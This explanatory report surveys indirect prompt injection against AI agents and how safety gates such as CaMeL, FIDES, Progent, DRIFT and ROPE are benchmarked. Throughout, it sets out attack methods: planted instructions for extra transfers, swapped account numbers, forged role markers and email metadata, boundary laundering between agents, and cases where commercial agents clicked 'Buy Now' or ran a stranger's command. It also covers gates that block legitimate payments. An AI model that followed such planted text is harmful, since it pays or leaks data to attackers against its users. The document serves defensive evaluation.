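# Testing whether agent safety architectures reduce prompt injection: benchmark design, structural attacks and semantic attacks

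## Indirect prompt injection and how defences against it are scored

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model to read material and take actions on a user's behalf. An attacker without direct access to the agent plants text where the agent will later read it, such as in a web page, an email or a shared file, to steer the agent towards the attacker's goal. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and demonstrated the attack against Bing's GPT-4 chat and against code-completion tools. The term "prompt injection" is slightly older and also covers typing hostile instructions straight into a model.

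Developers have responded by building checks, permissions and separations around the model, which together make up a safety architecture. Many report that attacks almost never succeed against their architectures. Readers can interpret these reports only if they know which attacks were tested and what counted as success.

### The agent loop

When a user writes a request, the software around the model adds it to the model's context, which is all the text the model reads before producing its next output. The context already holds a system prompt, in which the developer describes the agent's job and tools. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which names a tool and gives the arguments to run it with. After a tool call, the software runs the tool and appends the result to the context, and the model reads the whole context again. This repeats until the model produces a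 final answer. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly these steps, and *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds optional steps for database lookups and written reasoning.

The running example is a banking task from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment whose applications include a mock bank. The user asks the agent to pay the bill in a text file. Suppose the file holds a payee, an account number and an amount. The agent calls a tool to read the file, calls the transfer tool with those values, and tells the user that it has paid. Whoever wrote the file, not the user, supplied the account number and the amount.

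### Why the model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

The surrounding software handles the user's request and the bill as separate objects, but the model reads them as one text. Markers label each part of the text with a role, such as user or tool result, and the model is trained to obey some roles and only take information from others, but nothing enforces this distinction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, explains that the model only ever predicts the next token (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write).

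David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that input can't become part of it. This works because SQL's grammar separates commands from values. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that natural language has no such grammar. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and that designers should concentrate on limiting what a model can do when an injection succeeds.

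Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, measure how well a model distinguishes instructions from data. They take a task (such as classifying the sentiment of a passage), the passage itself, and a short unrelated instruction called a probe (such as naming the collective noun for crows). They run the model twice, once with the probe among the instructions and once with it inside the passage. If the output contains the word "murder", the model has answered the probe. The separation score is the share of probes that the model ignores in the data, counting only those it carries out when they are among the instructions. A model that carries out 90 of 100 probes among the instructions, and ignores 36 of those 90 in the data, scores 36/90, or 40%.

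No model tested achieved high separation on a dataset of 9,160 such items, and prompt engineering and fine-tuning either helped little or made the model less useful. The models dated from 2024 and answered single questions without tools, so the result is mostly of historical interest. But *ASIDE* (2025), which tries to build the separation into the model's architecture, still uses the same score.

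In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for the cause of prompt injection in models' internal states. They wrapped identical web text in the markers of each role and trained small classifiers to identify the role from those states, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. On real conversations, the classifiers also responded to style, identifying text that sounded like a user as user text even inside the markers for a tool result. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attack success rose from 2% where measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

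That is a correlation, but Ye and colleagues also tested the effect of style experimentally. They planted forged reasoning written in the model's own style, which worked 61% of the time. When another model rewrote it to keep the argument but remove the style, success fell to 10%. It seems, then, that a model can give a sentence in the bill file the user's authority because it sounds like the user.

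### The threat model

A threat model specifies who can do what. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual one for agents. The evaluator trusts the user, the model, the software that runs the tools and any defence the operator has installed, but not the content that tools return. The tools work properly. An email service, for example, delivers messages faithfully, and the attack is in the text a stranger wrote in one of them. The attacker can write to at least one entry point, a place where their text reaches the agent, but cannot alter the system prompt, the user's request or the model's weights. In the bill example, the user and the bank are honest, and the attacker has written or altered the file.

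Evaluations differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who knows neither the user's request nor which defence is running, while Narisetty and colleagues assume one who knows the whole design, including the defence. A defence could stop the first attacker but not the second, so attack rates measured under these two assumptions are not directly comparable.

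Treating the user's request as trusted is also a simplification. Greshake and colleagues described attackers who trick people into pasting hostile text into their own requests, which the evaluator would then wrongly classify as trusted.

### Attack A and attack B

In attack A, the attacker adds text to the bill file asking for an extra transfer to their own account. If the agent complies, its log shows two transfers where the user requested one. In attack B, the attacker changes only the payee's account number in the file. The agent reads the file, makes a single transfer of the right amount to the attacker's account, and reports success.

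A is a structural attack because it succeeds only through an action or data flow that the user's task did not call for, which is visible in the form of the agent's actions. B is a semantic attack, which corrupts the meaning of the agent's actions while leaving their form permitted. A semantic attack need not involve money or even a consequential tool. For example, a planted passage can make the agent give its user a false summary of a document.

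Other authors make nearly the same distinction in different terms. Ma and colleagues distinguish calling a tool the user never asked for from calling a legitimate tool with arguments the attacker chose. Wang and colleagues distinguish "action switching" from "parameter manipulation", and give a fraudulent account number as an example of the latter. *MobileProbe* (2026), an evaluation of phone agents, includes a case much like A, in which the agent confirms a meeting by email and then also texts the time to the attacker.

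In another *MobileProbe* case, the user wants one set of temporary tattoos and the agent orders two. This resembles B, but the user stated the quantity, so a check that compared the order with the request would catch the change. The same check would find no mismatch if the altered argument were one that the user had left to the file. B is semantic only because the user said to pay the bill without specifying the account.

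One might object that B is not prompt injection at all, since the altered file contains no instruction. A human clerk would fall for the same invoice fraud. There is something to this, and it would be unfair to fault a filter for missing an instruction that does not exist. Still, the user loses the money either way, and Choi and colleagues do count attacks of this general kind as indirect prompt injection: the agent goes on doing the user's task, but with data that the attacker controls. (Their own attacks are more elaborate than B. They forge data that only the tool should supply, such as the sender of an email.)

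Wang and colleagues tested several defences on agents running GPT-4o-mini. The ones that brought action switching close to zero barely improved on the undefended agent against parameter manipulation. A test made up only of attacks like A would have missed that, so there is also a practical reason to include attacks like B.

Other papers use "structural" to describe the form of the injected text, whereas the definition above concerns what the agent does. Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, apply the word to injections that forge the markers between roles, so that the model mistakes planted text for a user's message or an earlier tool result. Wang and colleagues use "structural encoding" for attack text in formats such as Base64 or ASCII art. Forged markers can be used in either kind of attack. They might produce the additional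 transfer of attack A, or make a false account number look as if the bank had supplied it.

### The families of defence

Defences based on prompt wording change the text around the incoming content, for instance by marking untrusted passages or repeating the user's request after them. Content filters are classifiers or models that read incoming text and remove or flag what looks like an injected instruction. Model training trains the model to give less weight to instructions that arrive as data. Structural gates are rules enforced outside the model that allow or block an action by its form: which tool it uses, which arguments it passes, and where the data came from.

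Published groupings do not match this one exactly. Wang and colleagues treat model training as a separate level, while Ma and colleagues split it between their prompt-level and system-level groups, so a claim about "system-level defences" may also cover defences other than gates.

### Attack success and utility as fractions

Debenedetti and colleagues score an agent with three fractions, and most later work uses some version of them. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal. Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task; Debenedetti and colleagues also require that the attack had no side effects. Each attacked run pairs one user task with one attacker goal, and the first version of AgentDojo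 had 97 user tasks and 629 such pairs.

Suppose a tester runs the bill task ten times without an attack and the agent pays correctly in eight runs. Benign utility is 8/10. The tester then runs it ten more times with attack A in the file, with these invented results:

| What the agent did | Runs | Attack succeeded | User's task completed, no side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid the bill and nothing else | 5 | no | yes |
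| Paid the bill and made the additional transfer | 3 | yes | no |
| Made only the additional transfer | 1 | yes | no |
| Made no transfer | 1 | no | no |

The ASR is 4/10 and utility under attack is 5/10. Without the condition about side effects, utility under attack would be 8/10 on the same runs, so a reader needs to know which version a tester used. ASR and utility under attack need not add up to one, because in the last run neither the user nor the attacker achieved their goal.

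Attack B is harder to score. The program that checks the outcome must compare the account number used in the transfer with the genuine one, because a check only for a single transfer of the right amount would record a successful theft as a completed task. If the agent has no other source for the genuine number, it cannot complete the task, and the best it can do is stop and ask. In that case, a utility under attack of zero does not mean the agent performed badly.

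An agent that refuses every request has a perfect ASR of 0/10, because the attacker never succeeds. However, its benign utility and utility under attack are also 0/10. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes report the complement of utility under attack, which they call the untargeted attack success rate. The refusing agent scores 100% on this measure, the worst possible result.

Real defences can move in this direction. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Progent, a gate that checks tool calls against privilege rules, had the lowest ASR against action switching, but its utility without any attack was below 30%. It also ran faster than the undefended agent, which they attributed to early refusals cutting tasks short. Narisetty and colleagues, working for a security vendor, tested Progent on part of AgentDojo with a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B. Average ASR fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, but utility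 under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, a relative loss of about 40% that ASR alone doesn't measure.

A model can also have a low ASR because it is less capable, not because it is more secure. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and they suggest that weaker models often fail to complete the attacker's task even when they try to follow the injected instructions. On the office tasks in the Qwen test, ASR was 0% both with and without the gate, so those tasks could not show whether the gate worked.

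### Static and adaptive attacks

An ASR depends on the set of attacks used to measure it. In a static attack, the tester reuses injection text that was written before the defence, without changing it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the text based on how the defended agent behaves or what they know about the defence. A static test of the bill agent would put the same request for an additional transfer into the file every time. An adaptive attacker would check whether the money arrived and, if it did not, try something else. Ma and colleagues model an attacker with this kind of limited feedback, who can count the diverted payments that arrive but cannot tell how many attempts failed.

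Static tests are easy to run and repeat, so they are useful for checking that a change to an agent has not broken an existing protection. They are a poor guide to how a defence will perform against someone trying to get past it, because a filter can score well by recognising the wording of published attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues warned of this in 2024 and intended AgentDojo to be a framework to which others would add new attacks. Two years later, Ma and colleagues observe that most defences are still scored against the fixed texts supplied with such benchmarks. Narisetty and colleagues report that the adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of twelve published defences, although the attack success rates originally reported for the majority of the twelve were near zero.

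## Working out what a structural gate can stop

A structural gate enforces explicit rules, so a tester can often work out from its design which attacks cannot succeed, and should do this before running any. With a content filter, the tester has little choice but to run attacks and count how many the filter stops.

### Writing down the promise

A gate's guarantee is a conditional statement about what the agent can do. For the bill agent, it might be that if the gate treats everything in the bill file as untrusted, and its policy accepts only trusted account numbers for transfers, then no account number that appears only in the file can reach the transfer tool. The operator has to make sure both conditions are met, and a tester can check whether the gate then blocks those account numbers. The guarantee doesn't cover the transfer amount or what the agent tells the user afterwards.

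To state what an unfamiliar gate guarantees and under what conditions, the tester needs to know what the gate checks, who writes the policy, whether a language model takes part in the decision, and which attacks the check rules out if the policy is right. The tester can then separate three causes of successful attacks that an attack success rate (ASR) counts together. If the conditions held and the attack did something the guarantee excludes, the implementation has a bug. If a condition failed, the policy or the labelling is at fault. If the guarantee never covered the attack, the gate worked as designed and the operator needs some other protection.

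### The reference monitor and the Biba rule as a checklist

Narisetty and colleagues compare gates using two older ideas from computer security. One is the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt to use a protected resource against a policy. It must always be invoked, be tamperproof and be small enough to verify.

"Always invoked" means every route to a consequential action passes through the check. A gate on the transfer tool fails this requirement if the agent can also run shell commands and pay through the bank's website. "Tamperproof" means an attacker can't alter the check or its policy. An attacker who plants text can act only through what the agent reads, so the tester should ask whether any of it can change the rules. "Small enough to verify" means a person can inspect the whole check and confirm that it is right. A few lines of code that compare an account number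 with a list meet this requirement easily, but as Narisetty and colleagues point out, it is hard to meet when a language model writes a new policy for each request.

The other idea is the Biba model, which gives every program and every piece of data an integrity level. A program that reads data below its own level drops to the level of that data, and no program may write to anything above its level. In the bill example, the language model starts at the user's level and drops to a stranger's level when it reads the file. It can then no longer authorise a transfer, which requires the user's level. It can regain that level only by endorsement through a trusted channel, for instance if the user confirms the account number.

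Applied strictly, this rule stops both attack A (the additional transfer) and attack B (the altered account number). It also stops the agent from paying the genuine bill, because the genuine account number comes from the same file. A usable gate therefore has to relax or bypass the rule somewhere, and much of the work of reading a design is finding where.

### Keeping the planner away from the file

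Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern avoids the drop in integrity by never letting the planning model read untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the pattern as a privileged model that sees the user's request and chooses the tool calls, paired with a quarantined model that reads outside content but has no access to privileged tools.

In attack A, the privileged model reads the request to pay the bill. It plans to open the file, have the quarantined model pick out the account number and amount, and make one transfer. The attacker's added text reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot make transfers, so there is no second transfer. The text might still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's account number. The single planned transfer would then go to the attacker, turning attack A into attack B.

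This pattern relies on separation for protection, so it doesn't need a model to judge individual tool calls or a person to write a policy. Narisetty and colleagues list it only as a design and don't report any measurements of its drawbacks.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, is a working system built on the same pattern. Its privileged model expresses the plan as a Python program. For the bill, the program might look like this:

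```
bill = read_file("bill.txt")
details = quarantined_model("Find the account number and amount", bill)
send_money(details.account, details.amount)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program. It tags every value with a capability, which is a record of where the value came from and who may read it. At each tool call, ordinary code compares these records with the operator's security policies.

Peters-Gill and colleagues divide CaMeL's security guarantee into control flow and data flow. Control-flow integrity means the agent can only follow a plan fixed in advance by trusted information. It needs no policies and is enough to stop attack A, because the program above contains one transfer and nothing in the file can add another.

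Control-flow integrity does not fix the number of transfers in every task, though. If the user asks the agent to pay every bill listed in a file, the program will loop over the bills, and any bill the attacker adds to the file will produce another transfer without departing from the plan. Untrusted data can also decide which of the program's existing branches runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a violation.

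CaMeL's data-flow protection depends on its policies, such as a rule against emailing private data to someone who has no permission to read it. Without a policy on the account argument, CaMeL lets attack B through. A policy requiring account numbers to come from the user would stop attack B but would also stop the genuine payment.

Narisetty and colleagues give the results from CaMeL's own paper. Using OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for the undefended agent, and used 2.7 to 2.8 times as many tokens. No injection within its threat model succeeded, but this result covers only the attacks that CaMeL's developers set out to stop.

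Some tasks are harder under CaMeL because the privileged model has to write the code that will process a tool's output before the tool has returned anything. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the output format to every tool, as CaMeL's developers had done. A request such as "do what this email asks" is harder still, because the privileged model cannot read the email.

### Labelling what the model has read

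FIDES, introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to the Biba rule. It labels data by integrity (whether it is trustworthy) and confidentiality (who may see it). The labels follow the data as the agent uses it, a technique called dynamic taint tracking. Before a tool call takes effect, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy.

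Suppose the policy requires trusted data for every transfer, and the agent opens the bill, which is labeled untrusted. If the planner reads the text, whatever it proposes next also becomes untrusted, so the gate blocks both the attacker's additional transfer and the genuine payment. FIDES can also hide selected content from the planner, so the planner stays trusted and can continue with other work. However, the account number in the hidden bill is still untrusted, so a policy that requires a trusted account number would still block the payment.

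The confidentiality label is meant to stop attacks that leak data. If the planted text contains an instruction to email the user's bank statement to a stranger, the gate can block the email because the statement's label does not permit that reader.

Both protections depend on someone assigning the right labels. Narisetty and colleagues warn that FIDES's deployed form treats unlabeled data as trusted, so a tester should check that every tool labels the outside content it returns. Costa and colleagues limit their claim to explicit flows, where data itself passes into a tool call, and exclude information that leaks through the agent's choices. They report a "modest loss in utility" on AgentDojo, but Narisetty and colleagues found no headline figure to quote.

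### Deriving permissions from the request

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the planner read everything but restricts the tool calls it can make. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes Progent's rules, which allow or forbid a tool depending on its arguments and can specify what happens instead when the gate blocks a call. Users can write the rules or have a language model write them for each request, and ordinary code then applies them.

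Given the request to pay the bill, the model might allow the file tool for that one file and the transfer tool for any recipient, since the user didn't name one. The agent reads the bill and proposes the genuine transfer, which passes. It then proposes the attacker's transfer, which also passes, because a rule applied to each call separately can't distinguish the two. A tighter rule would name the permitted account, but the account is unknown until the agent has read the file.

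Progent deals with this by updating the policy as the agent works. After a tool call, it uses one prompt to ask a model whether the result might require new restrictions, and another to give the model the result and ask for an updated policy. The model therefore reads any attacker text in the result when it writes the policy. An attacker has to get past both prompts, but *Extending the Formalism* notes that the defence still depends on the model ignoring malicious instructions in tool outputs. So although Progent's check is tamperproof in the checklist's sense, an attacker may be able to change the policy it enforces.

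Progent therefore guarantees only that the agent won't make calls the current policy forbids. If the attacker had asked for a password change, which the bill task doesn't need, the gate would have refused it unless a policy update had allowed it. Attack A uses a tool the task needs, so stopping it depends on how tightly the model wrote the rule.

Narisetty and colleagues cite Progent's own results, in which ASR fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench, another benchmark for agents with tools. Both tests used static attacks. Progent is also easier to add to an existing agent than CaMeL or FIDES, because an operator can run it as a proxy between the agent and its model without rebuilding the agent.

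DRIFT (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the request. A model predicts the sequence of tool calls the task should need and writes a checklist for their arguments. While the agent runs, a model judges whether its next action fits the plan. The plan for paying the bill would be to read the file and make one transfer. The attacker's second transfer departs from that plan, so the judging model would presumably refuse it in most cases.

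That is weaker than exclusion by construction. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *ROPE* that a model making this judgement while the agent runs has to read the attacker's content, so it can be attacked too. Attack B is harder for DRIFT to stop, because a plan based on the request alone cannot contain the genuine account number. The checklist must either leave the account number unspecified or include a guess.

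A guessed value can cause harm even when there is no attacker. The ROPE paper describes a run in which the user asked the agent to download a document that Lily had linked in an email and send her a summary. DRIFT's checklist contained a made-up address for Lily. When the agent tried to use her real address from the email, the gate blocked it because it did not match the checklist, and the summary went to the made-up address.

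### Tracing each argument to its origin

ROPE lets the agent read anything and call tools in any order, but checks where certain arguments came from. Before deployment, someone identifies the tools that change something outside the agent or send data out, and lists their sensitive arguments, meaning those through which an attacker could do harm. In the ROPE experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 drew up this list and the researchers reviewed it. Each sensitive argument gets a default rule. For the transfer tool, the sensitive argument is the recipient, and the default rule accepts a recipient only from the user's request or from an authenticated source that the request names.

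When a request arrives, a model called the router reads it along with trusted facts about the user's account. The router identifies any named sources and can override default rules that do not suit the task. It never receives tool outputs. As the agent works, ordinary code labels the content the agent reads as trusted or untrusted, based on its origin. The trusted content is the user's request and identity, anything from an authenticated source that the user named, and the user's own records, such as a log of past payments. Everything else is untrusted, including a file the user named if the platform cannot trace all of its text to an authenticated author.

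In the central check, a rule m accepts a set of origins A(m) and admits a value v if and only if v occurs whole in some text whose origin is in A(m). Because v must occur whole, a trusted text that mentions notevil.com does not make evil.com admissible. Other rules fix the permitted value in advance or, for arguments such as the wording of an email, permit any value. The gate allows a call only if every sensitive argument has a value that its rule admits.

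In attack A, the attacker's account number appears only in the bill, so ROPE blocks the additional transfer. It blocks attack B and the genuine payment for the same reason. The ROPE paper records a case with no attack, in which a user asked the agent to fetch and pay an electricity bill and the gate blocked the payment because the payee appeared only in the bill. If the user had paid this company before, the router could have chosen the rule that accepts the user's own records. It could also have removed the restriction on the recipient, but then the gate would have allowed both attacks.

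Ma and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, ROPE stops any value that appears only in attacker-writable text from reaching an argument with an origin rule, however the attacker words the text. The platform's identity stamps must be accurate, the user's records must hold only values of trusted origin, and the list of tools and sensitive arguments must be complete. The proof does not establish that the user wanted the action. If the rule accepts values from the user's records, an injection might still prompt an unwanted transfer to an account already in those records.

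No model takes part in the check itself, but the router model writes policy, and the protection the check gives depends heavily on how well it does so. The ROPE paper tests this on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks make an agent revise its plans as it discovers new information. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, ASR was 0.3% when Claude Opus 4.8 was the router and 5.8% when the cheaper Gemini-3-Flash was. Across 60 tasks, Opus loosened 2 default rules and Gemini-3-Flash loosened 67. When routers could not loosen any default, ASR fell to zero with every router, but clean utility with the cheaper ones was only 15% to 18%, compared with 36.7% for the unrestricted Opus router.

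Across four agent models on AgentDyn, ROPE with the Opus router had an ASR of 0.2% to 0.3% under a static attack. With ROPE, the agents completed 59% to 84% as many clean tasks as they did without a defence. ASR was higher on AgentDojo, at 3.7% to 4.6%, partly because some attacks there succeed through the agent's reply, which checks on tool calls don't cover.

### When one agent instructs another

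The designs described so far assume a single agent. Many systems now have an orchestrator, an agent that divides up the work and calls other agents as tools. Each of those agents treats the orchestrator's message as its user's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that CaMeL's guarantee can fail in such a system even if every agent runs CaMeL.

Suppose the bill agent is now an orchestrator that directs two other agents, one that reads files and one that makes payments. The files agent returns the bill. The orchestrator's planner does not read it, but its program pastes the text into a message asking the payments agent to pay this bill. The payments agent's planner reads the whole message, including the text the attacker added, as a trusted request and writes a program with two transfers. Attack A succeeds although each agent follows its own plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary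 laundering.

The researchers demonstrated this with three agents running GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the researchers planted an instruction in the applicant database. The orchestrator and the database agent wrote the same programs as before, but the notification agent also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

They also prove that the problem is general, assuming that agents can pass any tool's result into another agent's instructions. In any hierarchy with at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, untrusted data shapes the overall plan for at least one possible user request. The proof does not show that such requests are common.

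Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving planner reads the instruction but cannot see the contents of the variables, which its program retrieves when it runs. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and each variable keeps a record of where its value came from when it passes between agents. In the example, the payments agent's planner would read only an instruction to pay with the supplied details, so it would write one transfer, but the account number could still be the attacker's.

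Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect with MultiAgentDojo, a benchmark they built by dividing AgentDojo's tools among several agents. They tested five models with no security policies set, so their results cover only control flow. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

The difference between 0.2% and 0.0% is about nine successful attacks in 4,745 runs, all of them on GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is weak statistical evidence for the extension, but all of those attacks worked by boundary laundering, which the new design rules out, and that is better evidence. GPT-5.5 had an ASR of 0.0% without a gate, so its runs provide no evidence about security either way.

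Most of the loss in task success came from CaMeL itself. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks for several agents, running CaMeL on each agent lowered task success by 21.6 points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 points and a further 0.85. More capable models seem to be better at planning before they see the data.

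### What the gates cost in completed tasks

The developers' own figures come from different models and test conditions, so they are a poor basis for comparing gates. In AutoDojo, Ma and colleagues ran four gates on the same 57 AgentDojo tasks without attacks. Their main results cover GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-Haiku-4.5, and an appendix covers two more models. The table shows how much each gate lowered benign utility, rounded to whole percentage points.

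| Gate | Three main models | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 4 to 7 | 4 | 11 |
| ROPE | at most 7 | 11 | 16 |
| DRIFT | 18 and 25 on two models; a gain of 4 on Gemini-2.5-Flash | 26 | 30 |
| CaMeL | 30 to 40 | 25 | 51 |

One task is worth almost two points here and each figure comes from a single run, so the gap between Progent and ROPE on the main models may be due to chance alone. CaMeL's losses are too large for chance to explain, and they are far above the 7 points its developers reported. The developers used o3, a stronger planner than most of these models, which may explain part of the difference. They also measured utility under attack, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

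The ranking also depends on the tasks. On AgentDyn, benign utility without a defense was 46.7% with GPT-4o-mini and 36.7% with Gemini-2.5-Flash. Progent reduced it to 6.7% and 1.7%, DRIFT to 18.3% on both models, and ROPE to 43.3% and 25.0%. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn because it would have needed extensive new policies, but they cite results from AgentDyn's developers, in which CaMeL scored zero on benign utility, utility under attack and attack success rate.

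These comparisons warrant some caution. Ma is the lead author of both the AutoDojo and ROPE papers, so ROPE's small performance loss on AgentDyn is not an independent finding. The results also differ for ROPE on AgentDyn with the same GPT-4o-mini agent, as AutoDojo reports 43.3% and the ROPE paper reports 36.7%.

### Which attacks each gate excludes

The table applies each promise to the bill task. "Excluded" means the attack cannot succeed if the gate's conditions hold, whatever the attacker writes. The password change stands for any action the task does not need.

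| Gate and policy | Password change | Attack A: second transfer | Attack B: altered account number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual LLM | Excluded | Excluded | Gets through |
| CaMeL, no policies | Excluded | Excluded | Gets through |
| CaMeL, account number must come from the user | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded, but so is the genuine payment |
| FIDES, both tools require trusted data | Excluded | Excluded, but so is the genuine payment | Excluded, but so is the genuine payment |
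| Progent, model-written policy | Excluded unless a policy update allows it | Gets through if the policy leaves the recipient open | Gets through if the policy leaves the recipient open |
| DRIFT | A model decides | A model decides | Depends on whether the checklist leaves the account open |
| ROPE, default rules | Excluded if the new password appears only in the file | Excluded, but so is the genuine payment | Excluded, but so is the genuine payment |
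| CaMeL on each of several agents, no policies | Possible through boundary laundering | Possible through boundary laundering | Gets through |
| Multi-CaMeL, no policies | Excluded | Excluded | Gets through |

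## Listing the attacks a structural gate lets through

A structural gate checks only the form of a proposed action. It can't check whether an account number belongs to the electricity company, or whether a user who approved a payment understood it. A tester can look for the attacks a gate misses by asking what an attacker could change without altering anything the gate checks.

### Attack B at two gates

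The simplest gate is a tool allowlist, which names the tools the agent may use. For the bill task, it contains the file tool and the transfer tool. The agent opens the altered bill, then proposes a transfer of the right amount to the attacker's account. Both tools are on the list, so the gate allows the payment. Adding limits to the list doesn't help much. A limit of one transfer would stop attack A but not attack B, which makes only one. A cap on the amount wouldn't stop attack B either, because the amount is the one the user expects. The log differs from that of a genuine payment only in the account number.

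Because the account number appears only in the file, a provenance gate either blocks the payment or asks the user to confirm it, as it would with the genuine bill. Blocking prevents the theft, but a user who is asked to confirm can catch the fraud only by comparing the number with another source, such as last month's bill.

### Seven classes of missed attack

The same reasoning gives seven classes of attack, which the table applies to the bill task.

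| Class | Example in the bill task | Why a gate may allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value in a requested action | The bill gives a false account number or an inflated amount | No rule covers that argument, or the rule accepts the bill as a source |
| Goal reached only with authorised tools | A supplier already in the user's records gets paid for work it never did | Every call and every argument satisfies the policy |
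| Corrupted facts or metadata | A forged note makes it look as if the user's accountant has checked the bill | The gate checks the payment but not the reasons for it |
| Misleading text as the output | The agent tells the user to phone a number that belongs to the attacker | There is no tool call to check |
| Approval won by deceiving the user | The user confirms the payment because the agent says it is going to the usual account | The policy accepts the user's approval |
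| Persuading a model that writes the policy | Text in the bill leads that model to permit a second recipient | The gate correctly enforces a bad policy |
| Side channel | An outsider learns something private from the number or timing of permitted requests | Each request is harmless by itself |

The table includes persuading the policy model and leaking data through a side channel because a tester who looked only for altered meanings would miss them. Neither is a semantic attack in the strict sense. The first changes which actions the gate permits, and the second sends information out by a route the gate doesn't monitor.

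### Wrong values and authorised tools

A gate that restricts one argument of a tool call can still let an attacker influence the others. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo et al., 2026), a position paper led by researchers at NVIDIA, examines the rule that CaMeL applies to transfers in AgentDojo's mock bank. Roughly, the recipient must come only from the user and must be allowed to see the other arguments. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for flowers he bought from a certain shop. The agent looks up the price online, where planted text makes it seem higher. The user named Joe, so the gate allows the transfer and the agent pays him too much. The operator could require the amount to come from the user as well, but then the agent couldn't do the task, because the user left it to find the price.

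Xiang and colleagues add that most benchmarks would not reveal this weakness. The attacks in these benchmarks usually try to trigger a fixed tool call that looks quite different from the one the task needs, such as posting misinformation to Slack when the user wanted a summary. An attack that changes $100 to $1,000 in a transfer the user requested is harder to stop. To test for this weakness, a tester can go through the arguments of each consequential tool and write an attack for every argument the user leaves unspecified.

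Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to corrupt any argument. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to book a hike if tomorrow is dry and otherwise buy two cinema tickets. Whoever controls the forecast the agent reads can choose between two purchases that the user has authorised. The harm is small in this case, but it can be much larger with a coding agent. Suppose a developer asks one to investigate a bug report whose reproduction steps download and run a script. Running code is part of the job, so a policy that permits the job may well permit the script, which could steal the developer's passwords.

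There is little evidence about how well gates resist attacks of this kind. Narisetty and colleagues found low attack success rates when they tested Progent, but they did not try an attack that uses only authorised tools. They name that as their next study.

### False facts and forged metadata

Agents rely on information that they treat as coming from the software itself, such as the sender of an email or the record of which tools have already run. Choi and colleagues use the term "agent data injection" for attacks that forge this information. In the output of an email tool, for example, the mail service fills in the sender and the correspondent writes the body. An attacker can format part of the body to look like another email in the list, sent by one of the user's colleagues. An ordinary program would still read this as one email, but the model may read it as two and attribute the second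 to the colleague.

The paper defines the attack by comparing it with the familiar kind. Let I be the instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text, and let a plus sign mean that the text sits inside that part:

```
Instruction injection:  LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)
Agent data injection:   LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)
```

An attacker's text in untrusted data can affect a model in two ways. The model may behave almost as if the text were an instruction, or almost as if it were trusted data. A defence that only separates instructions from data does nothing to prevent the second.

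Unlike a database parser, a language model doesn't need an exact match to recognize a boundary between records, so marking special characters as plain text protects it much less. Choi and colleagues forged records with several kinds of punctuation that a parser would not accept as structure, and GPT-5.2 still gave the attacker's answer in 36% to 43% of cases.

They also demonstrated the attack on commercial products and reported the flaws to the vendors. A forged page element in one product review could make three browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, click "Buy Now" while summarising the reviews. Three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) ran a stranger's command that appeared to come from a project's maintainer.

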